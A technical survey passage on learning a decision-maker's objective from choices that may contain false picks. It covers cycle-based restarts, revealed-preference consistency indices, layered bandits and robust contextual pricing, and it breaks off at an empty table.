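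The theorem allows this, because C is a thousand here and regret against the best actions may include a term of order C. No learner could do better from these records alone, since a demonstrator who really prefers item 3 would have produced the same records. The number of restarts is thus only a lower limit on the number of false picks, and there may be false picks even if the learner never restarts.

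A more serious worry is that a few false picks could cause losses in many later honest rounds. This happened in the earlier example of the fast route and the quiet route, where no contradiction appeared.

Binary search has the same weakness, and *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) describes a remedy. If the learner knows that at most c answers are false, it can ask each question 2c + 1 times and accept the majority answer. A learner that observes a demonstrator can't do this because it doesn't choose the menus, and it may not know c.

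With the two routes, the learner could halve its interval forever, always finding values that fitted the data and always being wrong about the next menu. This can't happen in the ordering problem because the number of orders is finite. With 20 items, the learner can make at most 92 mistakes before a single order remains. If an honest pick then contradicts this order, it closes a cycle. A false arrow can therefore remain only while it causes few mistakes. Either the menus stop involving the comparisons it gets wrong, or they involve them often enough for a cycle to expose it.

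### Ties and a taste for variety

The test requires items to have distinct weights. If two items have the same weight, an honest demonstrator may choose the first on one occasion and the second on another. These choices create arrows in both directions, so the learner restarts even though neither choice was corrupted.

Such restarts can ruin the guarantee even when C is zero. The error-free example has four items, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and we can add a fifth that is also worth 0.2. An unlucky learner loses 1.6 over the example's four menus. The next two menus offer the two equal items, and the demonstrator picks each of them once. These picks look contradictory, so the learner restarts. If the same six menus keep repeating, the learner can lose 1,600 over 6,000 rounds even though all the demonstrator's picks are optimal.

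With honest picks, the learner can merge the items on a cycle, and Oki and Sakaue show that both of their error-free bounds still hold when it does. But merging is unsafe once picks can be false. In the three-item example, it would have made items 2 and 3 equal after round 4, and the learner could have kept recommending the worse one. A single false pick can even erase every difference in value. If the learner already knows the full order and a false pick puts the worst item above the best, all the items lie on one cycle and would be merged.

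Ties do not produce cycles if the demonstrator always breaks them the same way, for example by picking the item that comes first in the catalogue, because the picks are then the same as if the weights differed by tiny amounts. People who are indifferent between two items are unlikely to be this consistent.

Near-ties are probably a bigger problem in practice than exact ones. If two items are worth 0.2000 and 0.2001, the theorem applies, but every pick of the slightly worse item counts as a corrupted round. Someone who hardly notices the difference may make hundreds of these picks, each losing only 0.0001 but possibly triggering a restart. Such errors would have little effect on a bound in terms of the cumulative suboptimality D. Oki and Sakaue leave open the problem of proving such a bound for their setting without bringing back a dependence on T.

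When the menu allows several units of an item, one pick can be enough to cause a restart. The shopper in the earlier example fills a box with twelve bottles from six wines, taking at most four of each. With distinct weights, the best box contains four bottles of each of the three best wines. Suppose the shopper instead takes three bottles each of four wines. For any two of those wines, the shopper could have swapped a bottle of either one for a bottle of the other, so the pick creates arrows in both directions between them and the learner restarts at once. The shopper may simply like variety, which no linear objective with distinct weights can express. If every box is like this, the learner restarts in every round and never keeps an arrow.

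### Menus without swaps

The guarantee also depends on M-convexity. Suppose a shop always offers the same two packages, one with items worth 0.9 and 0.7 and the other with items worth 0.4 and 0.2. The customer can't swap just one item, so no pick ever adds an arrow. The centre of gravity gives all four items equal weight, so the packages tie. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of the worse package, it loses 1 in every round and never learns from the customer's honest picks. It can't detect false picks either, because a graph without arrows has no cycles.

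On M-convex menus, the learner always predicts the pick correctly in a round that adds no new arrow. This fails in the example of the two packages. The learner could instead use a more general consistency test, ruling out objectives directly and restarting when none is left. That would solve the two-package example, but the example of the two routes shows that it gives no guarantee for menus in general.

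### What a restart throws away

A cycle shows that one of the picks behind it was false, but not which one. In the three-item example, the cycle consists of the false arrow from round 2 and the true arrow from round 4. If item 3 were really worth more than item 2, the same records would still contain one false pick, but it would be the one in round 4. The learner also doesn't count how often each comparison has occurred, so ten honest picks of item 2 over item 3 leave a single arrow, and one false pick in the other direction is enough to delete it.

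How much the learner loses to an error depends on when the error occurs. Early on, a false arrow may go undetected for many rounds, but a restart at that stage discards little. Once the learner has the full order, it detects a false pick in the same round. Such a pick could be improved by a swap, so it adds an arrow from a worse item to a better one. The existing arrows already lead from the better item to the worse one, so the new arrow closes a cycle, and the restart discards everything the learner had learned.

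An attacker can exploit this. In the four-item example, the learner has learned the full order after four rounds, with a loss of 1.6. If the attacker then falsifies one record to show the item worth 0.7 chosen over the one worth 0.9, the learner deletes six true arrows, and the same four menus can add another 1.6 to its loss. Ten such attacks can raise the total loss from 1.6 to 17.6, although the ten false picks are together worth only 2 less than the best ones. A better proof therefore could not remove the factor C + 1 from this algorithm's bound.

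The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues avoids this factor, but its guarantee covers only regret, not the number of wrong recommendations. Running several copies of a learner at once, an approach from contextual pricing, introduces a multiplicative factor similar to that of restarting.

Even within the arrow graph, the learner does not have to delete every arrow. When each menu has two items, each pick adds at most one arrow. Oki and Sakaue describe this case as a simple model of preference feedback, where people compare two options to train a machine-learning system. The learner can use any order that fits its arrows and, when a pick closes a cycle, delete only the arrows on that cycle. The remaining arrows contain no cycle, because every cycle must have passed through the new arrow, which was deleted.

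This gentler repair has a better guarantee than the full restart:

- Every cycle contains at least one false arrow. Only corrupted rounds add false arrows, and each adds at most one, so the learner repairs the graph at most C times.
- A cycle has at most d arrows, so the repairs delete at most C·d arrows in total.
- Every mistake adds an arrow, and the graph never holds more than d(d − 1)/2 of them. The number of mistakes is therefore at most d(d − 1)/2 + C·d.

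For 20 items and three corrupted rounds, the limit is 190 + 60 = 250 mistakes. With restarting, the limit is 763 for the same kind of learner and 371 for the centre of gravity. Each further corrupted round raises the limit by 20 mistakes, compared with 191 or 93 with restarting.

The argument is weaker for larger menus. A false pick of five books out of ten can add 25 false arrows, each of which may need its own repair. The argument also does not extend directly to the centre of gravity, because deleting arrows enlarges the set P_t by an amount that the volume argument does not bound. The repair still deletes true arrows along with the false one. To delete as little as possible, the learner would have to record all the picks and find the smallest set whose removal leaves no cycle.

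## Counting inconsistent choices in a finished record

Economists studied how few choices must be deleted from a record to make the rest consistent long before online inverse optimization existed. They start with a complete record of what someone bought and at what prices, and ask whether any utility function (a rule that gives every option a value) explains all of it. If none does, they measure how far the record is from consistency. These methods make no recommendations as choices arrive, so they can't replace an online learner. But they show how much anyone can infer about errors from the choices alone.

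### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper spends $20 a week on coffee and tea:

| Week | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 8 coffee, 4 tea | $20 | $13 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffee, 9 tea | $20 | $16 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week-2 basket and had $7 left for more of both goods, so the week-1 basket must have higher utility. In week 2 the shopper could have bought the week-1 basket and had $4 left, so the week-2 basket must have higher utility. No utility function that rises with the quantities can satisfy both conditions.

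In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a purchased basket is revealed preferred to any basket that cost no more at the time, and strictly revealed preferred to any that cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. Checking pairs of purchases is enough when there are two goods, but *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that this is a weaker test than GARP when there are three or more.

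Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient. If a record satisfies it, some continuous and strictly increasing utility function explains every purchase. The requirement that utility increases matters because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets could have produced any record.

The proof constructs the utility function. For each week t, GARP guarantees a utility level u_t and a positive value λ_t for an extra dollar, such that for all weeks s and t

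u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t · (cost of basket s at week t's prices − cost of basket t at those prices).

The estimate of a basket's utility from week t is then u_t plus λ_t times how much more the basket costs than basket t at that week's prices. The utility function takes the lowest of these estimates. Any basket the shopper could afford in week t costs no more than basket t, so its utility is at most u_t. The inequalities ensure that basket t has a utility of exactly u_t, so no affordable basket was better.

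GARP is much easier to satisfy than the online problem's assumption of a linear objective. A shopper who always spends half the budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP at any prices, although no linear objective can represent this taste for variety.

### The largest consistent subset

*Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference* (Houtman and Maks, 1985) looks for the smallest set of purchases whose removal makes the rest consistent. The Houtman–Maks index is the share of purchases that remain. For the coffee and tea record, the index is one half, and removing either week makes the rest consistent.

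An error is a purchase that was not optimal for the shopper's true utility function. Removing every error would leave purchases that the true utility function explains. The smallest number of purchases that must be removed for some utility function to explain the rest is therefore a lower bound on the number of errors.

The same argument applies to picks from menus, where the smallest deletion is at most the corruption count C. It is also at least the number of restarts in the online cycle test, because each stretch that ends in a restart contains its own contradiction.

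The bound can still be far too low. Suppose a shopper's partner makes 70 of the 100 purchases on a shared account and has different but consistent tastes. Leaving out the shopper's own 30 purchases is enough to make the record consistent. The index then counts at most 30 errors when there are 70, and the purchases it leaves out may be the correct ones.

Small errors can go almost entirely uncounted. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, simulated shoppers who have a fixed utility function but whose spending shares vary randomly around the best ones, so practically every purchase is slightly wrong. Yet in records of 200 purchases of five goods with the least noise, the largest consistent subset contained 199.6 purchases on average.

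Even choices made at random look partly consistent. When He and Hu drew 200 purchases of two goods at random, the index was 0.52 on average, so only about 95 of the 200 had to be left out for the rest to be consistent. Longer records reveal more contradictions, so the index fell to 0.38 with 1,000 random purchases.

### The difficulty of computing it

Houtman and Maks draw a graph with one node per purchase and an arrow for each revealed preference, and look for the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no cycle. Their algorithm picks a node and tries both deleting it and keeping it. When it keeps a node, it adds an arrow from every node that points to the kept node to every node the kept node points to. If this gives another node an arrow to itself, the algorithm must delete that other node. It abandons a branch once further deletions cannot improve on the best solution so far.

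The number of branches can double with every node, and Jan Heufer and Per Hjertstrand report in *Consistent Subsets* (2015) that the method is infeasible for larger records. No algorithm is fast on every record unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a consistent subset whose size is within a constant factor of the largest.

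The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no two joined by a line, and turns it into a record of a shopper's purchases. Each point gets its own good and its own week, in which the shopper buys one unit of that good for $1. That week, the goods of neighbouring points are almost free and all other goods cost $2. The choices in two weeks are inconsistent with each other exactly when a line joins their points, so finding the largest consistent subset of weeks solves the network problem.

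This construction needs as many goods as purchases. In *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, Boodaghians and Vetta find that the problem is already NP-complete with three goods, so a method that was fast on every record would prove P = NP. With two goods, an algorithm only has to break up contradictory pairs, and these pairs form a type of graph for which a fast exact method exists.

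Records from real people may still be manageable, because the hard cases are unusual. He and Hu give each purchase a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no variable for whether to keep it. If a kept purchase is strictly revealed preferred to another basket, its score must exceed that basket's score by at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of purchases. A standard solver keeps as many purchases as possible. With this formulation, it solved all 119 reported records with noisy but purposeful choices, in 33 seconds on average. The best earlier formulation averaged 1,405 seconds and reached the one-hour limit on every record of 1,000 purchases. On one further record, the earlier formulation returned a subset of 487 purchases that still violated GARP. The largest consistent subset had 486.

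Records of random choices remain hard to solve. With five goods and 500 or more random purchases, He and Hu's solver did not finish any record within an hour. A solver stopped early still gives a valid lower bound on the number of errors if one subtracts its upper limit on the size of a consistent subset from the total number of choices. Subtracting the size of the largest subset found so far could give too high a number, because a larger consistent subset may exist.

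### Counting wasted money instead

The Houtman–Maks index ignores how bad an error is. Afriat's efficiency index, which many economists call the critical cost efficiency index, measures this in money. It shrinks all budgets by the same factor e when deciding what the shopper could have afforded, and looks for the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. (Strictly, this is a limit, since a contradiction may remain at the exact value.)

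In the coffee and tea example, the week-1 basket cost $16 in week 2, which is 80% of the budget. Once e falls below 0.8, the reduced budget no longer covers that basket and the cycle breaks, so the index is 0.8. The other comparison would hold until e fell below 0.65, but removing one comparison is enough to break the cycle. An index of 0.8 means that some utility function rates every purchase at least as high as all baskets that were more than 20% cheaper.

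The two indices can rank people in opposite ways. Suppose one shopper makes 100 purchases and only one pair is contradictory, to the same degree as the pair in the example. The Houtman–Maks index is 0.99 and Afriat's is 0.8. Another shopper's 100 purchases form 50 contradictory pairs, but every contradiction disappears when budgets shrink by 1%. This shopper's Houtman–Maks index is 0.5 and Afriat's is 0.99. C and the cumulative suboptimality D differ in a similar way, except that D adds up the losses, while Afriat's index depends only on the worst cycle.

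Afriat's index is also easy to compute. One can test GARP at e = 0.5, then at 0.75 if the data pass or 0.25 if they fail, and so on. Ten tests locate the index to within 0.001. Cherchye and colleagues give a fast algorithm for the exact value.

### Tests that random choices pass

A consistent record is impressive only if an inconsistent one was likely. Suppose prices stay the same and the shopper's budget rises from $20 to $25. Everything the shopper could afford in the first week costs less than the second week's basket, so the two purchases cannot contradict each other. Two purchases can contradict each other only if their budget lines cross, so that each budget allows something the other doesn't, or at least touch.

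Houtman and Maks cite studies of total consumption in the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States that found hardly any violations. This is weak evidence that people choose consistently, because incomes usually grow from year to year while relative prices change little, so the budgets rarely cross.

*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the usual way to measure this problem. The test's power is the share of simulated shoppers who violate GARP when they choose at random from the actual budget lines. In the coffee and tea example, a random week-1 basket is affordable in week 2 only if it lies on the third of its budget line with the most coffee, and a random week-2 basket is affordable in week 1 only if it lies on the third with the most tea. A violation requires both, so only one random shopper in nine violates GARP.

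More budgets give the test more power. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) applied Bronars's method to two experiments, one on sharing money and one on gambling. In the sharing experiment, random choices violated GARP in 75% of simulations, while 9% of the real participants violated it. In the gambling experiment, the figures were 91% and 44%.

Bronars's method can mislead when people's choices are far from random. If budgets cross far from the baskets that people buy, the test will rarely detect an inconsistent person, even if it often detects someone choosing at random. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also create artificial participants by combining choices that different people made. In one of their two-budget examples, 25% of these artificial participants violate GARP. In another with the same budgets but different choices, none do. Bronars's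 method gives about 12% for both examples.

Low power also weakens the lower bound on errors. The menus with the fast and the quiet route were an extreme case because they never produced a contradiction. The smallest deletion would have been zero choices, even though one pick was false.

### How consistent people are

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer made 22 decisions about dividing 100 tokens between two accounts. A token's cash value differed between the accounts and changed from one decision to the next. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be chosen, so dividing the tokens reduced the risk. All customers faced the same budgets and chose among 11 possible divisions, and one in ten received real money based on their choices.

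The researchers also had these customers' purchases of meat and vegetables for 24 months, which they combined into one purchase per month. They compared both sets of choices with random ones:

| | Experiment, customers | Experiment, random | Supermarket, customers | Supermarket, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Afriat index | 0.941 | 0.635 | 0.946 | 0.847 |
| Mean Houtman–Maks index | 0.883 | 0.697 | 0.925 | 0.860 |
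| Choices left out, on average | 2.6 of 22 | 6.7 of 22 | 1.8 of 24 | 3.4 of 24 |

In the experiment, 28% of the customers had no violations, and the median customer needed only two choices removed. Their choices were clearly not random, since only 1.5% of the random simulations had an Afriat index above 0.9. But the random column also shows that the count is a poor measure of how many choices were wrong. Someone choosing at random among 11 options would miss a single best one in about 20 of 22 decisions, yet removing fewer than seven choices is enough to make the rest consistent.

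The supermarket scores are just as high, but random purchases score almost as well. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) offers a stricter test, which assumes that a person chooses randomly until the data show otherwise. Chen and colleagues used a version that shuffles each person's spending shares across the budgets and checks whether the real record has a higher Afriat index than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. In the experiment, 77% of the customers passed, but only 23% passed on their supermarket purchases. Some of the inconsistency in the supermarket data may not be error, because tastes can change with the seasons and GARP assumes one utility function for the whole two years.

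The results from China make it doubtful that consistency is a general skill. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) might suggest that it is, because this earlier large experiment found that people with more consistent choices also tend to be wealthier. But in China, the same customers' Afriat scores in the experiment and the supermarket had a correlation of −0.01, and their Houtman–Maks scores had a correlation of 0.05. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores on three different tasks had correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. An error budget based on someone's behavior in a short experiment could therefore be badly wrong for the same person's everyday purchases.

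## Running several copies of a learner with different tolerance for errors

In the example of the fast and the quiet route, one false pick in round 1 misled the learner for the rest of the run. If two copies of the learner had split the rounds, the false pick would have misled only one of them. Methods for choosing advertisements and setting prices build on this idea by giving each copy only part of the data, so that at least one copy receives few or no false answers. They also limit the damage the other copies can do.

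### Contextual search

Suppose a website sets prices for holiday flats. Each flat has a vector x of features, such as location and cleanliness, and renters are willing to pay ⟨w*, x⟩ for it. The renters are the demonstrators, but they only accept or refuse a price instead of picking from a menu. Each round of contextual search goes as follows:

1. A flat with features x_t appears, possibly chosen by an adversary.
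2. The learner names a number.
3. The learner finds out whether the renter's value is at least that number. It never sees the value itself or its own loss.

Each answer still rules out all candidates for w* on one side of a hyperplane. But the learner's guess now determines where that hyperplane lies, so a bad guess also makes the question uninformative.

In *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (2020), Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues study this problem when renters answer falsely in some rounds. The rule of asking each question 2c + 1 times comes from another version of the paper. The absolute loss is the distance between the guess and the true value. The pricing loss is the value minus the price if the renter accepts, and the whole value if the renter refuses. For a flat worth $100, guesses of $99 and $101 both have an absolute loss of $1, but pricing losses of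 $1 and $100.

Without false answers, the best methods have a total absolute loss of order d log d and a total pricing loss of order d log log T. For a million rounds, log log T is only 2.6.

### Layers that receive few of the rounds

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, devised the method of running several copies for a different problem, in which a website chooses which advertisement to show and learns only whether the visitor clicks on it. Competitors may send bots that distort the results. Here the corruption C is the total change in the rewards, so turning 16 clicks into non-clicks gives C = 16.

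A standard learner shows the ads in turn and drops an ad once its click rate is clearly lower than another's. About log T false results at the start are enough to make it drop the best ad. It never shows that ad again, so it cannot discover the mistake.

Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of this learner, which they call layers. Each round goes to layer 1 with probability 1/2, to layer 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, with the tiny remaining probability going to layer 1. With 16 false results, the layers can expect the following:

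| Layer | Share of the rounds | Expected false results | Chance of receiving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 1/64 | 0.25 | 78% |

Layer 4 receives one false result on average and has a 0.2% chance of receiving more than four. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a layer with a share of 1/C receives corruption of at most ln(1/δ) + 3 with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 1%, this bound is 7.6, whether C is 16 or 16,000. The learner can therefore give every layer the same small allowance for errors without knowing C, and the layers differ only in how many rounds they receive.

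The adversary must not know in advance which layer will receive a round. Otherwise it could save all 16 false results for layer 4.

Layers 1 to 3 may still be wrong, and they receive most of the rounds. So whenever a layer drops an ad, all lower-numbered layers drop it too. Suppose ad A is better than ad B, but false results have made layers 1 and 2 drop A. Layer 4 compares the two ads on mostly uncorrupted data and eventually drops B, which removes B from layers 1 to 3 as well. Layers 1 and 2 now have no ads left, so in their rounds the learner uses the lowest layer that still has one and shows A. A mistake in layer 1 can't spread to layer 4, because a layer's removals only affect the layers below it.

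The drawback is that if layer 4 needs 200 rounds of its own to drop B, the learner takes about 3,200 rounds in total and may show B in most of them. This delay is why C multiplies the clean regret instead of adding to it. For two ads whose click rates differ by Δ, the regret is of order (C log(T/δ) + log T) · log(T/δ)/Δ with probability 1 − δ. Lykouris and colleagues measure regret against the best single ad under the altered rewards, but using the original rewards changes it by at most C.

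A learner that knows C can do better with one copy by widening its margins of error, which gives regret of order (C + log(T/δ))/Δ. But this regret includes the C term even when no results are false. Using layers increases regret on clean data by only a factor of log T. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) extends the layers to a continuous range of options.

### Discarding a candidate only after enough contradictions

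The website has a short list of ads, but a learner in contextual search has infinitely many candidates for w*, so each layer needs a way to shrink its knowledge set without removing w*.

Suppose first that the learner knows at most c answers are false. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' method, the learner removes a candidate only when more than c answers contradict it. Only false answers can contradict w*, so at most c do, and the learner never removes w*.

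In this example, c is 1, flats have two features and w* is (0.7, 0.7). The learner always guesses the flat's value under (0.5, 0.5), the centre of its knowledge set. The renters answer "higher" for a flat with features (1, 0), "lower" for (0, 1), and "higher" for both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The second answer is false.

| Candidate | Answers that contradict it | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
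| (0.7, 0.7), the true w* | second | 1 | stays |
| (0.9, 0.3) | none | 0 | stays |
| (0.7, 0.2) | third, fourth | 2 | removed |
| (0.2, 0.2) | first, third, fourth | 3 | removed |
| (0.2, 0.7) | all | 4 | removed |

An ordinary knowledge set would have excluded w* after the second answer. The candidate (0.9, 0.3) fits the answers better than w*, so the learner can't keep only the best-fitting candidates.

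The candidates that survive may form a region with dents or even separate pieces, whereas the volume argument needs a convex set. The learner therefore looks for a single flat cut that removes part of the knowledge set and leaves all the surviving candidates on one side. With three features, none of the cuts from the answers themselves may be safe, however many answers there are. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that some safe cut exists after enough answers:

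1. For each of the d dimensions, place two markers near the centre, one on either side. As long as the knowledge set is still wide in the direction of the flat's features, the answer contradicts at least one of these 2d markers.
2. After 2d(d + 1)c + 1 such answers, some marker has more than (d + 1)c contradictions.
3. Now take any weighted average of surviving candidates. By Carathéodory's theorem, it is also an average of at most d + 1 of them. An answer that contradicts the average must contradict at least one of these candidates, and each has at most c contradictions. The average therefore has at most (d + 1)c.
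4. The marker therefore lies outside the set of all such averages, and a flat cut can separate it from them. Because the marker is near the centre, the cut removes at least a fixed share of the volume, about 7%.

The learner needs 13 answers per cut with two features and c = 1, and 3,521 with ten features and c = 16. The number of cuts is of order d log(dT), so the total loss is of order c · d³ log(dT) when c is at least 1.

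Finding the cut is much harder than proving that it exists. To check a proposed cut, the algorithm tries every set of c answers that might be false. With 3,521 answers and c = 16, there are more than 10^43 such sets.

### Combining the layers when C is unknown

A learner in contextual search can't tell when its guess for C is too low, because it sees neither its losses nor which answers are false. It therefore can't start with a small guess and double it whenever necessary.

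Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead use about log T layers, with the same shares as for the ads. Each layer has a tolerance c of about 2 log(T/β), where β is the allowed probability of failure. When the learner cuts one layer's set, it makes the same cut in all lower-numbered layers. If a layer's set is already narrow in the direction of the new flat, the learner bases its guess on the highest-numbered layer whose set is also narrow in that direction.

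With C = 16, layers 4 and above almost certainly keep w*, but layers 1 to 3 may lose it. Once layer 4's set is narrow in a direction, the lower layers no longer cause large losses in that direction. Until then, each round in which they could cause such a loss has a 1/16 chance of going to layer 4 instead and helping it make its next cut. Layers 1 to 3 therefore cause roughly 16 times as much loss as layer 4.

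With probability 1 − β, the total loss is of order d³ · log(dT) · log T · (C + log T) · log(1/β). This holds for both the absolute loss, measured against the true value, and the pricing loss, measured against what the renter was willing to pay in that round.

The bound is informative only for very long runs. With ten features, a million rounds, C = 16, β = 1% and constants set to one, the bound is about 31 million, although the learner can't lose more than a million. With 100 million rounds, it is about 60 million, which is below the maximum possible loss of 100 million. A simple gradient method from the same paper has an expected absolute loss of order √T + C, or about 1,000 in the million-round example, and it doesn't need C as an input either. The method does not work for the pricing loss, where a guess slightly above the value loses the whole sale.

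Computation is an even bigger obstacle. For a million rounds and β = 1%, each layer's tolerance is about 37. Even with two features, a layer then has to consider more than 10^50 sets of possibly false answers.

The theorem also allows honest renters' values to vary at random, but only very slightly. For ten features and a million rounds, the scale of this noise must be below a billionth of the price range, so ordinary indecision would count as corruption in almost every round.

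Later work reduced the bound for the absolute loss to order C + d log T by lowering the weight of contradicted candidates instead of discarding them.

### C + 1 copies and the highest price

Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Contextual Pricing*, need neither the counts of contradictions nor the search for a safe cut. They run C + 1 copies of a pricing algorithm designed for honest renters. Let R be a limit on both its total loss and its number of refusals when all answers are honest. Each round then has these steps:

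1. Every copy proposes a price, and the learner posts the highest.
2. If the renter refuses, only the copy that proposed this price receives the answer. The learner drops a copy once it has received more than R refusals.
3. If the renter accepts, one of the remaining copies, chosen at random, receives the answer.

Each answer reaches at most one copy, so C false answers can reach at most C copies. At least one copy receives only honest answers, and the learner never drops it, because honest answers cause at most R refusals.

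The learner doesn't have to know which copy this is. Suppose C is 2 and a flat is worth 0.58. The clean copy proposes 0.50, a copy misled by a false refusal proposes 0.20, and a copy misled by a false acceptance proposes 0.70. The learner posts the highest price, 0.70, and loses the sale, which uses up one of the third copy's R refusals. After enough refusals, that copy either lowers its prices or drops out. The learner then posts 0.50 and loses only 0.08. The copy that proposes 0.20 does no harm, because its price is never the highest.

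The proof bounds refusals and acceptances separately:

- Each copy can cause at most about R refusals, and each refusal loses at most 1, so refusals cost about (C + 1)R in total.
- If the renter honestly accepts the highest price, they would also have accepted the clean copy's lower price, so the learner loses no more than the clean copy would have. The clean copy may receive only one in C + 1 of these answers, so it learns up to C + 1 times more slowly, and its expected loss is at most (C + 1)R.

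False answers can add at most another C to the loss, so the total loss against the true values is of order (C + 1)R. Gupta and colleagues state this as (C + 1) · d log log T, but their detailed analysis gives R as d log log T + d log d. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term is 26 and the second is 23, so the second term matters in practice.

The user has to supply C. If C is too low, false answers may mislead every copy. A cautiously high C, such as 1,000, weakens the guarantee and makes the learner compute 1,001 prices in every round.

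The method also depends on prices being ordered. Routes that a learner recommends have no such order, so no rule like "take the highest" guarantees a recommendation at least as good as the clean copy's.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that no deterministic pricing algorithm can guarantee a loss of order C + log log T, even with a single feature and known C. Their proof uses a seller who has C + 1 products of unknown value and wants to find the most valuable one. If the seller treats them all as a single product with the highest value, each of the other C products causes at most one false refusal. An algorithm that guaranteed a loss that small despite C false answers would therefore find the best product faster than is possible.

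### What it costs not to know C

Gupta and colleagues propose a second version of their method for unknown C. It runs about log₂(T/δ) copies, and after an acceptance it gives the answer to copy i with probability 2^(−i). They state that, with probability 1 − δ, its loss is of order (C/δ + log(T/δ)) · R. Their proof relies on one of the rarely chosen copies receiving no false answers. But after a refusal, the method always gives the answer to the copy that proposed the price, so false refusals can reach every copy.

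This breaks the guarantee. Suppose all flats are worth 1, but the renters refuse every price above 0.5. With a million rounds and δ = 10%, there are 24 copies. If each copy needs at most ten refusals to learn a value of 0.5, 240 false refusals are enough to bring all their prices down to 0.5 or less. All the other answers are true, because someone with a value of 1 also accepts those prices. The learner loses about 500,000 over the million rounds, while the stated bound, with constants set to one, is about 24,000, and the gap widens in longer runs.

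Running more copies wouldn't solve this problem. Any learner that does well when the value is 0.5 must rarely post prices above 0.5, so renters with a value of 1 can pass for renters with a value of 0.5 by giving only a few false answers. A guarantee for unknown C therefore has to assume limits on what the adversary knows or count corruption differently.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where every item has the same value. The adversary may know the probability of each price, but it must decide whether to attack before the learner draws a price. The learner occasionally posts a price just above its estimate. If the buyer accepts, the estimate was too low. If the estimate was right, this check loses a sale, so the learner checks less often as the estimate keeps passing. The total loss is of order C + log² T, compared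 with C + log T when the learner knows C.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* extends these results to items with features. When C is known, its method keeps several sets of evidence instead of several copies of the learner. In a simplified version, the learner also finds out whether its price was close to the value, and it collects the prices reported as close in 2C + 1 separate batches. Each batch gives a cautious estimate of a new item's value, and the learner posts the (C + 1)-th highest. At most C batches contain a false record, so at least one of the C + 1 highest estimates comes from a clean batch, and the posted price is no higher than that estimate. At least one of the C + 1 lowest estimates also comes from a clean batch, so the price isn't far too low either. For example, if C is 1 and the estimates are 0.90, 0.57 and 0.56, the learner posts 0.57.

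Ordinary answers don't show which prices were close, so the learner needs more batches. Its loss is of order Cd + d² log T. If C is unknown, the learner uses a single batch with random checks, and its loss grows by a term of order d log² T.

The table compares the bounds on pricing loss for ten features and a million rounds, with constants set to one and the factors for the probability of failure left out.

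| Method | Needs C? | C = 0 | C = 16 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, Krishnamurthy and colleagues | no | 3.1 million | 6.6 million | 25 million | 226 million |
| C + 1 copies, Gupta and colleagues | yes | 49 | 840 | 5,000 | 49,000 |
| Batches, *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon* | yes | 1,400 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 11,400 |
| Random checks, *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon* | no | 3,300 | 3,500 | 4,300 | 13,300 |

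The C + 1 copies have the lowest bound up to about 33 false answers, and the batches have the lowest bound after that. Not knowing C adds about 1,900 to the bound for the batches, whatever C is, but the total can still be lower than the bound for the C + 1 copies with a cautious guess. If a user of the C + 1 copies sets C to 100 to be safe, the bound is 5,000 even if every answer is honest. The random checks have a bound of 3,300 in that case and 4,300 if 100 answers are false.

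## Lowering the weight of hypotheses instead of discarding them

One false answer permanently removes w* from an ordinary knowledge set. A learner can avoid this by giving every candidate a weight, which it lowers when an answer contradicts the candidate and raises when an answer supports it. A false answer lowers the weight of w*, but later correct answers can raise it again. Cai and colleagues credit Renato Paes Leme, Chara Podimata and Jon Schneider with the best bounds for this approach to contextual search, the problem of guessing what flats are worth.

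### Halving without zeros

Suppose all flats have the same unknown value between 0 and 1. The halving learner guesses the midpoint of its interval and discards the half that the answer rules out. We can also describe this with a density, a total weight of 1 that starts spread evenly over the interval. The learner guesses the median, then multiplies the density by 2 on the side the answer favours and by 0 on the other.

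The density method uses the factors 3/2 and 1/2 instead of 2 and 0. The median splits the weight equally, so the total stays at 1 with either pair. A density multiplied by 0 stays at zero whatever the later answers are, but two honest answers more than make up for a factor of 1/2, since 1/2 × 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/8.

In this example the true value is 0.60, the first answer is a false "lower", and all later answers are honest:

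| Round | Guess, halving | Loss | Guess, density | Loss | Density at 0.60 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
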